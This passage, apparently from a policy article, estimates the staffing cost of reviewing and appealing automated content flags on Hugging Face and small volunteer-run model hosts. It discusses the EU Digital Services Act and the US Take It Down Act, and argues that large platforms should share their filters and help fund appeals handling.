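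Appeals could cost more than reviews. If 20 of the wrongly flagged developers appealed each day and each appeal took an hour, appeals would add 7,300 hours of work a year, or more than four full-time jobs. At $100,000 a year per employee, reviews and appeals together would cost about $650,000 a year.

Hugging Face could presumably afford reviewers and an appeals process, especially under Nvidia. Huang says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, but he doesn't promise money for reviewers or appeals. A more accurate detector would also save money, because fewer developers would have reason to appeal.

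Uploaders shouldn't have to pay for appeals, because a fee would discourage hobbyists and students from appealing even when they were right. The EU's Digital Services Act largely follows this principle. If an uploader takes a dispute to an independent settlement body and wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The Act generally exempts small companies from this system.

A volunteer-run host with 30 uploads a day would get only about one flag every two days from the same detector. Volunteers could manage that volume but might struggle to meet deadlines such as the 48-hour limit in the US Take It Down Act, which includes weekends and holidays. They may also have to make legal judgments they aren't trained for and look at images of abuse.

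A volunteer who is unsure about a complaint will probably delete the material, since that takes less time and carries less legal risk. Some small hosts might close instead, leaving their users more dependent on Hugging Face and GitHub. Large platforms should therefore let small hosts use their filters for free and help pay for a shared team to handle urgent reports and appeals.
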